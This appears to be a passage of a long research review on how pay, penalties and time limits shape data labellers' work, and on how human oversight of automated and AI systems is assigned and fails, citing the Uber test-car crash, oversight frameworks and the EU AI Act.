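break-even penalty = (pay per label × extra labels from working fast) / (share of gold items × wrong labels avoided by taking care)

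Here that is (£0.20 × 20) / (0.05 × 10) = £8.

Withholding the 20p for a failed gold item is not nearly enough to make careful work pay better. Even if the vendor checked every label and paid only for correct ones, a labeller would earn £9.60 an hour by working fast and £7.60 by taking care. Yet the buyer gets better value from careful work. When every label costs 20p, right or wrong, a correct one costs about 21p from a careful labeller and 25p from a fast one.

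More gold items would lower the penalty needed. If they made up 20% of the work, the break-even penalty would fall to £2, but a fifth of the labels the vendor paid for would be ones it already had. Threatening to remove the labeller would cost the vendor less. If losing her account would cost her £400 in future earnings, she should slow down once each failure carries more than a 2% chance of removal. A bonus for accuracy is gentler, but in the experiment with building entrances it slowed people much more than it improved their labels.

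The example assumes she cares only about money. Many people take some care anyway, as the multitask model allows, so they need a smaller penalty.

A labeller also learns whose idea of care to follow from the gold answers. Suppose each label is a yes or a no, and the vendor's rule for the gold answers differs from the client's guideline on 10% of items. A careful labeller who would otherwise fail 5% of gold items will fail about 14% if she follows the client. If failures are heavily penalised, she has good reason to switch to the vendor's rule. But with only two gold items an hour, following the client brings her one additional failure about every five and a half hours. Unless someone explains the failures, she could take days to realise that the gold answers follow a different rule, and may conclude that she is getting tired.

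### Rejected work on Mechanical Turk

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a client can reject a finished task without giving a reason, pay nothing and keep the work. The rejection also lowers the worker's approval rate, which clients use to decide who may take their tasks.

The damage from a rejection depends more on how many tasks the worker has completed than on the mistake. Suppose a worker has completed 1,000 tasks and clients approved 990 of them. If another client rejects a batch of 50, her approval rate falls from 99% to 94.3%. A client that requires at least 95% will turn her away, and she needs 150 approved tasks in a row to get back to 95%. If she had completed 50,000 tasks with the same approval rate, the rejected batch would lower it only to 98.9%.

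McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016), in *Taking a HIT*, analysed 1,092 comments by 391 American workers on the platform's participation agreement. (A HIT is Amazon's name for a task.) Rejection came up in 437 comments, but 303 of those were in two threads about rejected work. In the other six threads, 18% of comments mentioned it, which is still a lot for subjects such as tax and payment delays.

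The workers accepted that clients should reject careless or dishonest work. They complained about rejections they couldn't have avoided or couldn't learn from. One was rejected for not following "the translation portion" of a survey that had no such portion. Others got a one-word reason, such as "invalid". Another asked how someone who had genuinely tried would know what to correct next time. Workers can write to the client, and a few had a rejection reversed, but the client doesn't have to reply.

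Many of the workers had therefore learned to protect themselves. They avoided unfamiliar clients and chose short, concrete tasks with obvious standards. They also focused on meeting the requirements the client could check. One used a character counter to write 50 characters more than the minimum. The client presumably set the minimum to get thoughtful answers, but length was what it could reject people for. Another worker said that many people spend hours researching how to avoid unfair rejections, time they could have spent doing better work for honest clients.

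McInnis and colleagues conclude that clients get work done with minimum effort. That is a reasonable inference from the comments, but they didn't examine any of the work, and they acknowledge that they heard only the workers' side.

They also describe how a programming error of their own broke one of their tasks. Within minutes, 36 workers had emailed them, and their own ratings as a client fell sharply on Turkopticon, a site where workers review clients. They withdrew the task and replied to everyone, and by the end of the day their ratings were higher than before. A client that had treated the failures as bad work would have rejected the work of 36 people and left the error unfixed.

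The researchers suggest a button for reporting broken tasks, a chance to repair rejected work, and tasks that stop as soon as a labeller fails a check, so that she can withdraw without harming her record. If the task stopped early, she would learn at once that she was using the wrong rule, but cheats could also find it easier to identify the checks. The researchers didn't test early stopping.

*Taking Rejection Personally* (Johnstone and Tate, 2018), an ethical analysis, also found the system skewed towards whoever evaluates the work. A Turkopticon campaign asks Amazon to limit how many rejections can count against a worker's approval rate. It doesn't ask for an end to rejections, because its supporters agree that some workers are bad.

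Harsh penalties may also drive workers away. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* reports a survey in which workers preferred reliable, reasonable pay to very high pay they might not receive. If a client rejects work unpredictably, workers with good records may therefore be more likely to leave than those with poor ones, because they have more to protect.

### Instructions before opinions

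Fear of rejection can also make a labeller put a client's view before her own. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues interviewed nine Mechanical Turk workers for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* as the workers labelled tweets for misogynistic hate speech. All nine used the platform mainly for money. Most put the instructions before their personal values, and one said, "I'm gonna do what my overlord's telling me to." They feared that clients might otherwise refuse to pay or stop giving them work.

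A man with more than four years on the platform was an exception. He felt that his experience and standing gave him some power to take his own view, and he left tasks that conflicted with his values. This fits how approval rates work, since a single rejection lowers the rate less for a worker with a long record, but he is only one person.

When the instructions were vague, the workers looked elsewhere for what the client wanted. One said she would normally message the client for more guidance, because clients had rejected her work before when the guidance was poor. She also said she had "been conditioned by the past tasks" to expect real hate speech to involve a call to violence. If so, an earlier client's definition was shaping her labels for a new client that had never asked for it.

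The interviews may exaggerate this obedience, because the workers were describing it to a client. The researchers had recruited them through Mechanical Turk and paid them $15 each.

A separate group of 109 workers labelled tweets for the same project, and their labels suggest that personal views still mattered. When they chose only between "hate speech" and "not hate speech", left-leaning workers matched the experts' labels 70% of the time, right-leaning workers 63% and centrists 58%. Agreement among the workers was very low, with an alpha of 0.15, where 1 is perfect. When they had definitions and examples of five kinds of hate speech, alpha was still only 0.16 on whether a tweet was hateful and 0.09 on which kind it was. Wanting to please the client evidently isn't enough when workers can't tell what it wants.

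Hettiachchi and colleagues also found that people who said they acted on their moral principles were less accurate (a correlation of −0.61). They suggest that accuracy requires workers to suppress their values. But these people also marked more tweets as hateful, and the experts had labelled most of the tweets as not hateful. Their lower accuracy could just reflect a lower threshold for calling a tweet hateful.

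### Less time for the same task

Expert contractors face different rewards and penalties, because brokers usually pay them by the hour and limit the time for each task. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people for a 2026 report in The Verge on Mercor and similar brokers. Nearly all said that as projects went on, demands grew, time limits shrank and pay fell. Most used pseudonyms because they feared retaliation.

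His report also explains how a change in what a client wants can hurt workers. An AI developer buys a batch of data, tests its effect on a model and asks for something slightly different. The new instructions take longer to follow, so the broker's price is now too low. The broker responds by cutting workers' pay or hurrying them.

Suppose the broker priced a task at four hours and $50 an hour, but the new rubric requires six hours. The extra two hours cost $100, which the broker can ask the client for or pay out of its own margin. If it keeps the limit at four hours instead, either the contractors work unpaid or the client gets less careful work. The client may never learn that the broker made this choice.

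Some contractors worked without pay. "Chris", a former reality television writer, told Dzieza that monitoring software called Insightful tracked him to the second. The company could deduct time that the software classed as unproductive, and if he stopped typing for a few minutes, he would get a message asking whether he had been working. He began switching the software off while he read the instructions. When he passed the time limit, he switched it off again and kept working unpaid.

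A contractor on $40 an hour who works five hours on a task but logs only three and a half earns $28 an hour. Her underreporting also makes the time limit look reasonable, because the broker's records show only the logged hours. The Indian labelling firms raised their targets as soon as most people could meet them. A broker that did the same with these records would tighten its limit without accounting for the hours that contractors worked but didn't log.

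Another contractor broke the client's rules to save time. Her job was to find retail tasks that AI models couldn't do, and the time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched off Insightful, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a prompt they couldn't handle, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human. Data companies forbid this because they are selling human expertise. She put the deadline, which she couldn't meet without AI, ahead of the rule against using it. This is one person's confession, but it is the clearest case in this reporting of time pressure changing the data.

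Companies told Dzieza that they need the software to count hours accurately and to catch people who use AI. The second reason is fair, since contractors do use AI. But in this case the contractor switched the software off.

The way a broker hands out tasks can also reduce what careful labellers earn. Suppose 20 labellers in the earlier example share a queue of 1,200 items, and 19 work fast while one works carefully. When the queue runs out after an hour, the careful labeller has finished about 41 items and earns about £8, while the others earn £12. If each labeller had her own 60 items instead, the careful one could finish hers in an hour and a half and earn the same £12.

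This is roughly what happened to "Victoria", the communications specialist who spoke to bianet. After the workforce on her project tripled, other workers took new tasks within seconds, and she spent unpaid hours refreshing the page.

In a survey of 160 American data workers for the Communications Workers of America, two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% received pay for the time when no tasks were available. At the median wage of $15 an hour, eight unpaid hours are worth $120. Although the survey was done for a union, answers about hours and pay depend less on opinion than answers about whether a time limit is fair.

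The union's report treats unclear evaluation metrics and time pressure as parts of one problem, workers' lack of control over how they do their jobs. That makes sense, because a worker who doesn't know how reviewers will judge her can't tell which parts of the work she can safely rush when time is short.

### Removal without a reason

Workers on DataAnnotation, Surge AI's platform, told Dzieza that the company often removes people without notice. Those removed log in and find no tasks. This happened to a Texan with a master's degree in divinity who had been training voice models. He wondered whether he had worked too much or his quality had slipped, but the support button no longer worked.

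A penalty can teach a labeller what a principal wants only if she knows what it was for. The Texan learned nothing that would help him do the job better, and anyone still on the project could only guess at the reason. On "Victoria's" project, according to bianet, people worried that one poorly rated task or a missed midnight update would get them removed. They had reason to be careful about everything, but the time limit didn't allow that, and they had no way of knowing what mattered most.

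Removal may also discourage people from reporting problems. Chris saw colleagues post on the project's Slack that a difficult task had taken them over the time limit, and the next day they were gone. He couldn't know why, but workers who saw this would hesitate to admit that a task needed more time. Managers then lose the information they need to set a realistic limit. When Chris asked for guidance, he got a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and the words "Use your judgment", and he pointed out that using it badly could get him fired.

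Projects can end for reasons unrelated to anyone's work. Ruth Fowler, a screenwriter, recounts in Longreads (2026) that she was hired for and fired from seven projects on four platforms between February and April. In November 2025, Mercor ended a project for Meta that paid $21 an hour, then invited the workers to do the same job for $16. Wilkins also reports in *Short Changed* that Mercor scrapped thousands of contracts and restarted the work at lower rates. Dzieza adds that the new project had no team leads or help channel, so workers who accepted the 24% pay cut had nobody to ask about the instructions.

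Clients can also cut off work directly. A worker at one of Meta's vendors told Tech Policy Press that Meta emptied all the work queues on the night a journalist's exposé appeared, while her employer searched for the leaker. This is one person's account, but it suggests that a client can stop people working without being their employer.

The companies have replied to some of these complaints. Mercor told Longreads that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change", and other companies said much the same. A Mercor spokesperson told The Verge that contract work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. That is a fair reply to people surprised when a project ended, but it doesn't explain why workers had less time for harder tasks. Another worker told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier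 suspended his account for an unspecified breach of policy and never paid him the $20 to $30 he had earned. Outlier replied but wouldn't answer specific questions, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*.

### Do worse conditions mean worse labels?

The testimony about working conditions is convincing, at least on some projects, because people on different platforms describe the same shrinking limits, unpaid hours and unexplained removals to different reporters, and the companies mostly defend these arrangements without denying them. It is harder to judge how common these conditions are.

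Some contractors earn good money. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes a school social worker in Florida who earns as much from 20 hours a week with Mercor as from 40 hours helping families. Dzieza met a playwright making $10,000 a month. *Voices of Workers* (2022), a study of a crowdworkers' forum, found recurring tension between workers and journalists over how the press portrays crowdworkers, and concluded that they are too varied for any single portrayal.

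The effect on labels is much less certain. The Communications Workers of America report claims that workers' lack of control lowers their output and makes AI systems riskier. But its survey asked workers what they thought of their time limits and training, and didn't compare their labels with anyone else's.

Bad conditions could coexist with good data. Brokers send work to reviewers, who may catch what a rushed contractor missed, and strict limits may remove people who were padding their hours. But those limits may also remove the most careful people and keep those who have learned to satisfy the software. Workers surveyed for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* regarded some controls, such as minimum response times, as biased and largely ineffective. These workers have a stake in the answer, but they also know how people get round the controls.

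A broker could settle much of this cheaply. When it cuts a time limit from eight hours to five, it could keep a random half of the contractors at eight for two weeks and have reviewers score both groups' work without knowing who had the longer limit. It would have to keep the rubric unchanged throughout, which might be the hardest part on many of these projects.

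## What goes wrong when it is unclear who oversees what?

A client can pay someone to redo a bad label, but an overseer often has only one chance to catch a problem. By the time anyone notices what she missed, the car has hit a pedestrian or the company has hired another applicant. Employers also tend to divide oversight among several people or add it to someone's existing job, so each person may assume that someone else will deal with a problem.

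The best-documented case is a fatal crash in 2018, which a US federal agency investigated in detail. There are few experiments on how people share oversight. Most other work consists of definitions and templates by lawyers, psychologists and computer scientists. These help describe the problem but don't measure how much harm it does.

### Nine purposes for one person

Lawmakers who worry about automated decisions often require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who takes part in the decision. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, complain that lawmakers rarely explain what this person is for. The paper lists nine possible purposes, some more defensible than others. The table applies these purposes to the employee who reviews a food-delivery courier's blocked account.

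| Purpose | What the employee would do | What she would need |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Lift a block that rests on a faulty location record | Evidence, time and the power to overrule the software |
| Resilience | Halt all blocking when the software malfunctions | A quick way to switch it off |
| Justification | Explain the block to the courier | Insight into the software's reasons |
| Dignity | Hear his side, so that a machine isn't his only judge | Time to listen |
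| Accountability | Answer for the decision | Real control, if the blame is to be fair |
| Standing in | Show that the company has done something about the risks | Only her presence |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Permission to take her time |
| Keeping a job | Remain employed | Only her presence |
| Interface | Enter his complaint and pass on the result | Access to the system |

Crootof and colleagues point out that one person often serves several of these purposes. For example, an employee who corrects a mistaken block can also explain her decision. But she can hardly serve all nine well, because some of them conflict. She has to act fast to provide resilience, but slowly to provide friction. To correct errors, she needs the power to overrule the software, but a company that only wants someone to blame may prefer her to have no power.

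She also doesn't have time to serve every purpose fully. Suppose she has 60 cases in an eight-hour day, or eight minutes each, and needs all eight to check the location records. If she also gives every courier a 15-minute call, she will finish only 20 cases. Her manager has to decide whether accuracy, a fair hearing or a short queue matters most. If he doesn't, she will either decide for herself or work at whatever pace the queue requires.

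Requiring a human isn't enough if no one has decided what that person is there to do. Crootof and colleagues describe software that Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud. An audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong when no human was involved, and 44% were wrong when a person had reviewed the case. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure how much the reviewers helped, but 44% is still a terrible error rate. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a human in every fraud decision, which would do little good if the new reviewers worked like the old ones.

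Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state the purpose of having a person oversee an AI system, or at least to make companies state it. The company then knows what powers to give the overseer, and outsiders can tell whether she is succeeding. Crootof and colleagues expect companies to resist when her real purpose is to take the blame, so they suggest lighter scrutiny for companies that describe the role accurately and fines for those that don't. Inaccurate descriptions may be hard to detect, because a company can write "corrects errors" on a form and still give the overseer 30 seconds per case.

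### What an effective overseer needs

If the purpose is to reduce risk, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can change what the system does, or what happens as a result.
- Knowledge, which they call epistemic access: she knows enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it.
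- Self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it out. She may lose this ability if she is exhausted, or if the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce risks, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

The overseer has no real power if her stop button doesn't work or her managers routinely ignore the "override" box she ticks. How much power she needs depends on the system. Someone working beside a factory robot may need to be able to stop it at once, while someone checking software that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report the fault.

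The two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, show what can happen when people don't know enough about the system they oversee. As Crootof and colleagues recount, Boeing had misled the US aviation regulator about an automated flight-control system, so the pilots' training materials didn't explain it adequately. The pilots were still supposed to take over if something went wrong, and Boeing at first blamed them for the crashes.

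Sterz and colleagues also hold that a person with power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for what happens, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has the right intentions. Several people can be responsible for the same risk. If an overseer and her employer could both have prevented a harm, both are responsible, and neither is excused by the other's responsibility.

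Employers can do the reverse and blame people without giving them power. Crootof and colleagues borrow M. C. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and the people who built it. *Don't blame me* (2026) suggests that people notice when they lack power. In its experiment, participants who had no meaningful choice before a drone crashed felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than participants who had one. The experiment measured feelings about responsibility and didn't test which group would be better at preventing crashes. But an employer that wants its overseers to feel responsible probably has to let them make meaningful choices.

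Unclear roles can undermine human oversight. An employee may have a working override button but not know she is allowed to use it. She may see a warning and think it was meant for a colleague. Or she may have two duties that conflict. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and also check the hiring software for unfairness. If the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper, she can't fully do both.

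Making an overseer accountable doesn't necessarily help. She may pay more attention if she expects to explain her decisions. But if she has to file a report every time she overrules the software, and never when she agrees with it, she may let doubtful decisions through. Sterz and colleagues present this as a plausible risk but don't measure it.

Their definition is useful for finding out why a particular overseer failed, but less useful for a team because it describes one person at a time. Two people can each have a stop button, good training and good intentions, and still both fail to press it because each believes the other is about to. Both arguably lack knowledge, since neither fully understands the situation, but the remedy would be to decide in advance who presses the button rather than to give each of them more training on the software.

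### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car was travelling at 45 miles per hour, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. Its software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross in front of the car. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard once a crash was unavoidable, and relied on the operator to brake instead. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking installed by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, which left the operator as the last protection.

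The operator was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Investigators found that the street lighting was good enough for her to have seen the pedestrian, who was 350 feet away when the software detected her. A driver who took a second and a half to react and then braked hard would have needed roughly 200 feet to stop. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

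Each car had previously carried two people. One watched the road while the other, the "event tagger", followed the car's path on a laptop and noted anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person. It told investigators that a new tablet had made tagging simple enough for the driver to do, and that the change let it run more test cars. The operator in the crash had started her training as a tagger and switched to the combined job on 25 October. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

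| | Before the change | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's seat | Watches the road, ready to take over | Watches the road and tags events on a tablet | Watches the road, ready to take over |
| Passenger seat | Follows the car's path on a laptop and tags events | Empty | Tags events and acts as a second lookout |
| Check on the driver | Infrequent review of video | Infrequent review of video | A camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and reports it to a supervisor |

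The combined job was flawed because the operator had to keep her eyes on the road but also record events on a tablet inside the car. This role conflict probably wasn't the immediate cause of the crash, because she was distracted by a personal phone, not the tablet.

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road and the automated system as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture for three contributing failures: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. The other contributing factors it listed were the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's weak supervision of testing.

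The statement of cause doesn't list the change from two operators to one as a separate factor. A second person might not have saved the pedestrian, since the tagger's job had been to look at a laptop. But the tagger would have been sitting beside a driver who, according to the NTSB, was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. Uber encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke its rules, which included a ban on phones. Once operators worked alone, no colleague was there to see her using the phone.

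The operator's duty was fairly clear. Her three weeks of training covered the phone policy and included instructions to keep her hands near the wheel and her foot near the brake. It was much less clear who was supposed to make sure that operators followed their training. The Tempe centre had 254 operators and 16 supervisors. Uber said managers checked random videos from the cameras inside the cars, but it had no record of how often, and admitted that they mostly did so after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 operators using their phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever watched a video of the operator involved in the crash.

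The gap was wider at management level. The testing division had no safety department, no manager whose only job was safety, and no document setting out who was responsible for assessing risks. The head of operations was responsible for both safety and keeping cars on the road. Someone in that position could easily see a second operator as a cost, because the same number of staff can run twice as many cars with one person in each.

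When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it brought back the second person in the car. This passenger now had an explicit duty to watch the road as a backup, which the old tagger had lacked. Uber also restored Volvo's emergency braking, reduced its maximum test speed to 25 miles per hour and improved its software. Because Uber made all these changes at once, it is impossible to tell how much the second operator improved safety.

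### Does a second pair of eyes help?

When two people oversee the same work, each may take less care because the other is there, which psychologists call social loafing. If each misses 20% of problems, and they work independently, only 4% get past both, but that share rises if either becomes less careful.

The other "overseer" could be a machine. Suppose an inspector checks circuit boards for defects after a robot has inspected them, and can see what the robot marked. She might look over every board and take her usual time, but pay less attention because she expects the robot to have found most defects. An employer that measured only the time she spent checking wouldn't notice the lapse in attention.

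She might relax less beside a human colleague, because people can talk to each other and may worry about what the other thinks of them. But she could also come to rely on a colleague who is usually right.

A second overseer can still help despite social loafing. Suppose one careful person working alone misses 20% of problems, and sharing the work makes each of two overseers miss 40%. If they make their mistakes independently, both will miss 16% of problems, which is slightly better than one person working alone. The benefit disappears when each misses about 45%, or when both tend to miss the same problems. The second case is more worrying, because overseers with the same training who look at the same screen will often overlook the same problem.

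Shared oversight can also fail after someone has noticed the danger. Crootof and colleagues describe how the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors and injuring 48. The captain had put an unreliable new navigation system into manual mode. He didn't know that manual mode removed safeguards and let crew members accidentally transfer steering between stations. The screen showed which station had control, but in type so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station was steering. The ship turned unexpectedly and seemed impossible to steer. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to building a modified version of the system and installing it on its destroyers over the next decade.

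The helmsmen needed to know which of them was steering. A larger label on the screen might have shown them, but adding more helmsmen would not have helped.

Participants in the grading workshops that Faas and colleagues ran asked for ways to exchange views with other overseers. This could reduce duplicated work and help overseers agree on borderline cases. It would also make their judgements less independent, so an employer that wants two separate opinions should have overseers discuss a case only after each has judged it.

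### Three layers of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to record who does what. The framework came out of a 2025 seminar of specialists in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. The paper defines oversight as a deliberate activity, so an organisation has to assign it to particular people and train them for it. An employee who happens to notice a fault isn't an overseer in this sense.

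They separate the task that the AI system performs from the oversight of that task, and then divide oversight into three layers:

- Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs. A radiologist corrects an error in one patient's AI-generated report.
- Systemic oversight deals with patterns. A developer notices that the system has become less accurate over many patients and retrains it.
- Compliance oversight deals with rules and contracts. A hospital's compliance officer uses patients' reports to order that retraining.

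People in every layer monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. They can also pass a problem to another layer. The radiologist can correct today's report, but she can't retrain the software, so she has to tell someone who can.

The layers are useful because a fault may be invisible from one of them. Suppose a system misses 3% of brain haemorrhages in most patients and 9% in patients over 80. A radiologist who sees two haemorrhages a month in very old patients will come across a miss about once every six months and probably think it was bad luck. A developer with data from 50 hospitals could find the pattern quickly, but will never see that a particular patient needs an operation tonight.

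One person can have several of these roles. The radiologist both uses the software and oversees it. This is often sensible because she knows the patient, but when the two roles require different decisions, it can lead to the kind of conflict that Sterz and colleagues describe.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template. For each layer, the organisation writes down the purpose of the oversight and the tools, people and procedures involved. The "people" section has separate entries for *authority*, such as permission to halt the system, and *responsibility*, such as the duty to monitor it and the point at which the overseer must act. This makes it easier to spot someone who has the duty but not the permission. A completed form for Uber's test cars would have had to name whoever was responsible for checking the videos.

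### Trying out the template

Gaube and colleagues filled in the template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they report that writing down roles and decision thresholds revealed a risk that each of the two designated overseers would leave problems to the other, so the roles needed clearer definitions.

The published hiring form lists three overseers for software that scores applicants from 0 to 100 from recorded video interviews. Poor sound causes transcript errors, especially for people whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower their scores. A hiring manager checks individual applicants, a technician watches the system's overall performance, and a compliance officer decides whether reported problems are unfair. The hiring manager can ignore a score and assess the applicant herself, and the other two can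 stop the scoring altogether.

The form has no entry for the overseers' authority, so readers have to infer it from the list of permitted actions. It doesn't set thresholds either. All three overseers are to use their training and discretion, and to report problems to one another.

Suppose 200 people apply and ten of them have bad microphones and foreign accents. The hiring manager, who also has to fill the job quickly, notices three of the ten, reassesses them herself and moves on. The technician sees that average scores have barely changed, and the compliance officer is waiting for a report. The other seven may lose their chance of an interview, although nobody has clearly neglected a duty.

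A more precise entry could prevent this by making clear when each person must act. For example, it could require the hiring manager to watch the video before rejecting anyone whose transcript has an error rate above 15%. If more than one applicant in 50 had such a transcript, she would tell the technician, who would have to switch off the scoring that day. Only the compliance officer could allow it to restart. The numbers are invented, and a real company would need to test them.

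The air traffic control form has a similar problem. It lists unclear responsibilities between controllers and their supervisors as a risk, but is itself unclear about who can turn off a system. One part gives both the authority to disable a malfunctioning system, while another leaves the decision to activate or deactivate a system to supervisors. There may be a sensible distinction between switching off one function in an emergency and shutting down a whole system. If so, the form should explain it, because a controller with two aircraft approaching each other has no time to ask.

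These exercises demonstrated the template but were not a trial of it. Small groups of the people who wrote the paper completed the forms for example systems, and the same people judged that the template helped. They didn't compare organisations that used it with organisations that didn't, or check whether anyone caught more errors afterwards. Writing down who may stop a system probably exposes some gaps, but the exercises don't show whether people then behave differently during a busy shift.

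*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding and closing responsibility gaps, which are situations where no person can properly answer for what an AI system did. A software team lists how the system behaves and what role each person has, looks for gaps between the two, and writes a requirement to close each gap. Experts gave the resulting documents higher average marks than documents from a standard method on six of seven measures of quality. However, most participants were students, and nobody tested the method on a real industrial project. The experts marked only the requirements, so the study can't show whether the finished software would be easier to oversee.

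### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act divides oversight of "high-risk" systems between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. Hiring software generally counts as high-risk, so the company selling the interview software would be the provider and the employer using it would be the deployer.

Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to put in place. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, disregard its output, stop it, and remain aware that she may rely on it too much.

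Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider.

Together, the two articles cover much of what Sterz and colleagues ask for. The provider supplies information and the means to intervene, and the deployer assigns a trained person who has permission to act. The articles cover self-control and good intentions less fully, although "support" could include enough time and regular breaks.

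The Act is less clear about the purpose of human oversight. Crootof and colleagues examined a draft and found that its oversight requirement mixed two purposes, correcting errors and protecting dignity. These can lead to different choices. An employer that wants accurate scores might have an overseer check a sample of applicants thoroughly, while one concerned with dignity might have a person look briefly at everyone.

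Article 26 also leaves the deployer to divide the work among several overseers. An employer could name a hiring manager, a technician and a compliance officer, and train all three, without settling which of them has to act first. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter because a second person who has seen her colleague's answer may look at the face less carefully.

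Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, a provider and a deployer could each do what its own article requires and still leave the overseer unable to stop the system. The provider might build a stop function that only a technical administrator can use, and describe it correctly in the manual. The deployer, an employer, might then appoint the hiring manager as overseer and give her written authority to stop the system, but not an administrator's password.

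## Whose interests does an overseer serve when the parties disagree?

Suppose the employer gives the hiring manager an administrator's password. She can now stop the software, and she knows checking it is her job. But her employer wants vacancies filled quickly, the software vendor wants customers to rely on its product, and regulators want her to prevent discrimination. Her duties may be clear even if no one has said whose wishes come first.

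One large experiment measured how professionals used fair and discriminatory advice from software, but none of them had conflicting orders. Outsiders learn about the evaluators now working inside AI developers from announcements and journalism. The best evidence on who should pay these evaluators comes from pollution auditing in India.

### A recruiter and a ranking

In a hypothetical case, a recruiter has 100 applicants, half of them women, for 20 interview places. Software ranks the applicants and puts 15 men and five women in the top 20. The recruiter's manager has told her to follow the ranking and finish in half a day. Her company has also told her to make sure nobody loses a place because of their sex.

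The split between men and women doesn't prove discrimination, because the men may be better qualified. To find out, she has to read the applications, which take six minutes each. Reading all 100 would take ten hours. She has four, which is enough to read the 20 that the software recommends and the 20 just below them. Even if she finds three women in the second group who are better than three men in the first, and swaps them, she will still miss a good applicant whom the software ranked 60th.

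| Party | What it wants | What it learns about her work |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | A shortlist, quickly | She used the whole four hours |
| The software's developer | Customers who rely on the ranking | She accepted 17 of 20 recommendations |
| The regulator | No discrimination | Nothing, unless someone complains |
| The applicants | A fair chance | Whether they got an interview |

The overseer's manager notices a late shortlist the same day, while a regulator might not hear about an unfair one for years, if ever. In common agency terms, the regulator and the applicants are principals who offer her no incentives, so she will accept the AI's ranking if she wants to avoid trouble.

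The recruiter's employer could settle much of this by ranking its own demands. In Gaube and colleagues' framework, an organisation can make safety the primary goal of oversight and efficiency a secondary one. For the recruiter, this might mean always reading the 20 applications below the cut-off, even if the shortlist is late. Her manager would then have to stop objecting to the four hours.

### Fair and discriminatory advice

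The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has run the closest experiment to this case. It published the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, in 2025, but collected the data in 2023. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe three steps:

1. In Italy and Germany, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. As a stand-in for a job, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. As a stand-in for a loan, they received money that tripled in value and decided how much to give back.
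2. The researchers trained software to predict who would do well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat.
3. Another 1,411 people, all of them personnel or banking professionals, each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The researchers randomly gave 474 of them the fair software and 477 the generic software, and left 460 to decide alone.

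Participants with software saw a grade for each applicant and the reasons for it, and they knew which version of the software they had. The researchers told those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Whether the software's advice was fair or discriminatory made no measurable difference to how closely participants followed it, and neither kind had much influence. When the software graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

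The Centre's own summaries can give different impressions of this. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that they were just as likely to follow it whether or not it was fair. Both are right, because participants followed fair and unfair advice equally often, but did not follow either very much.

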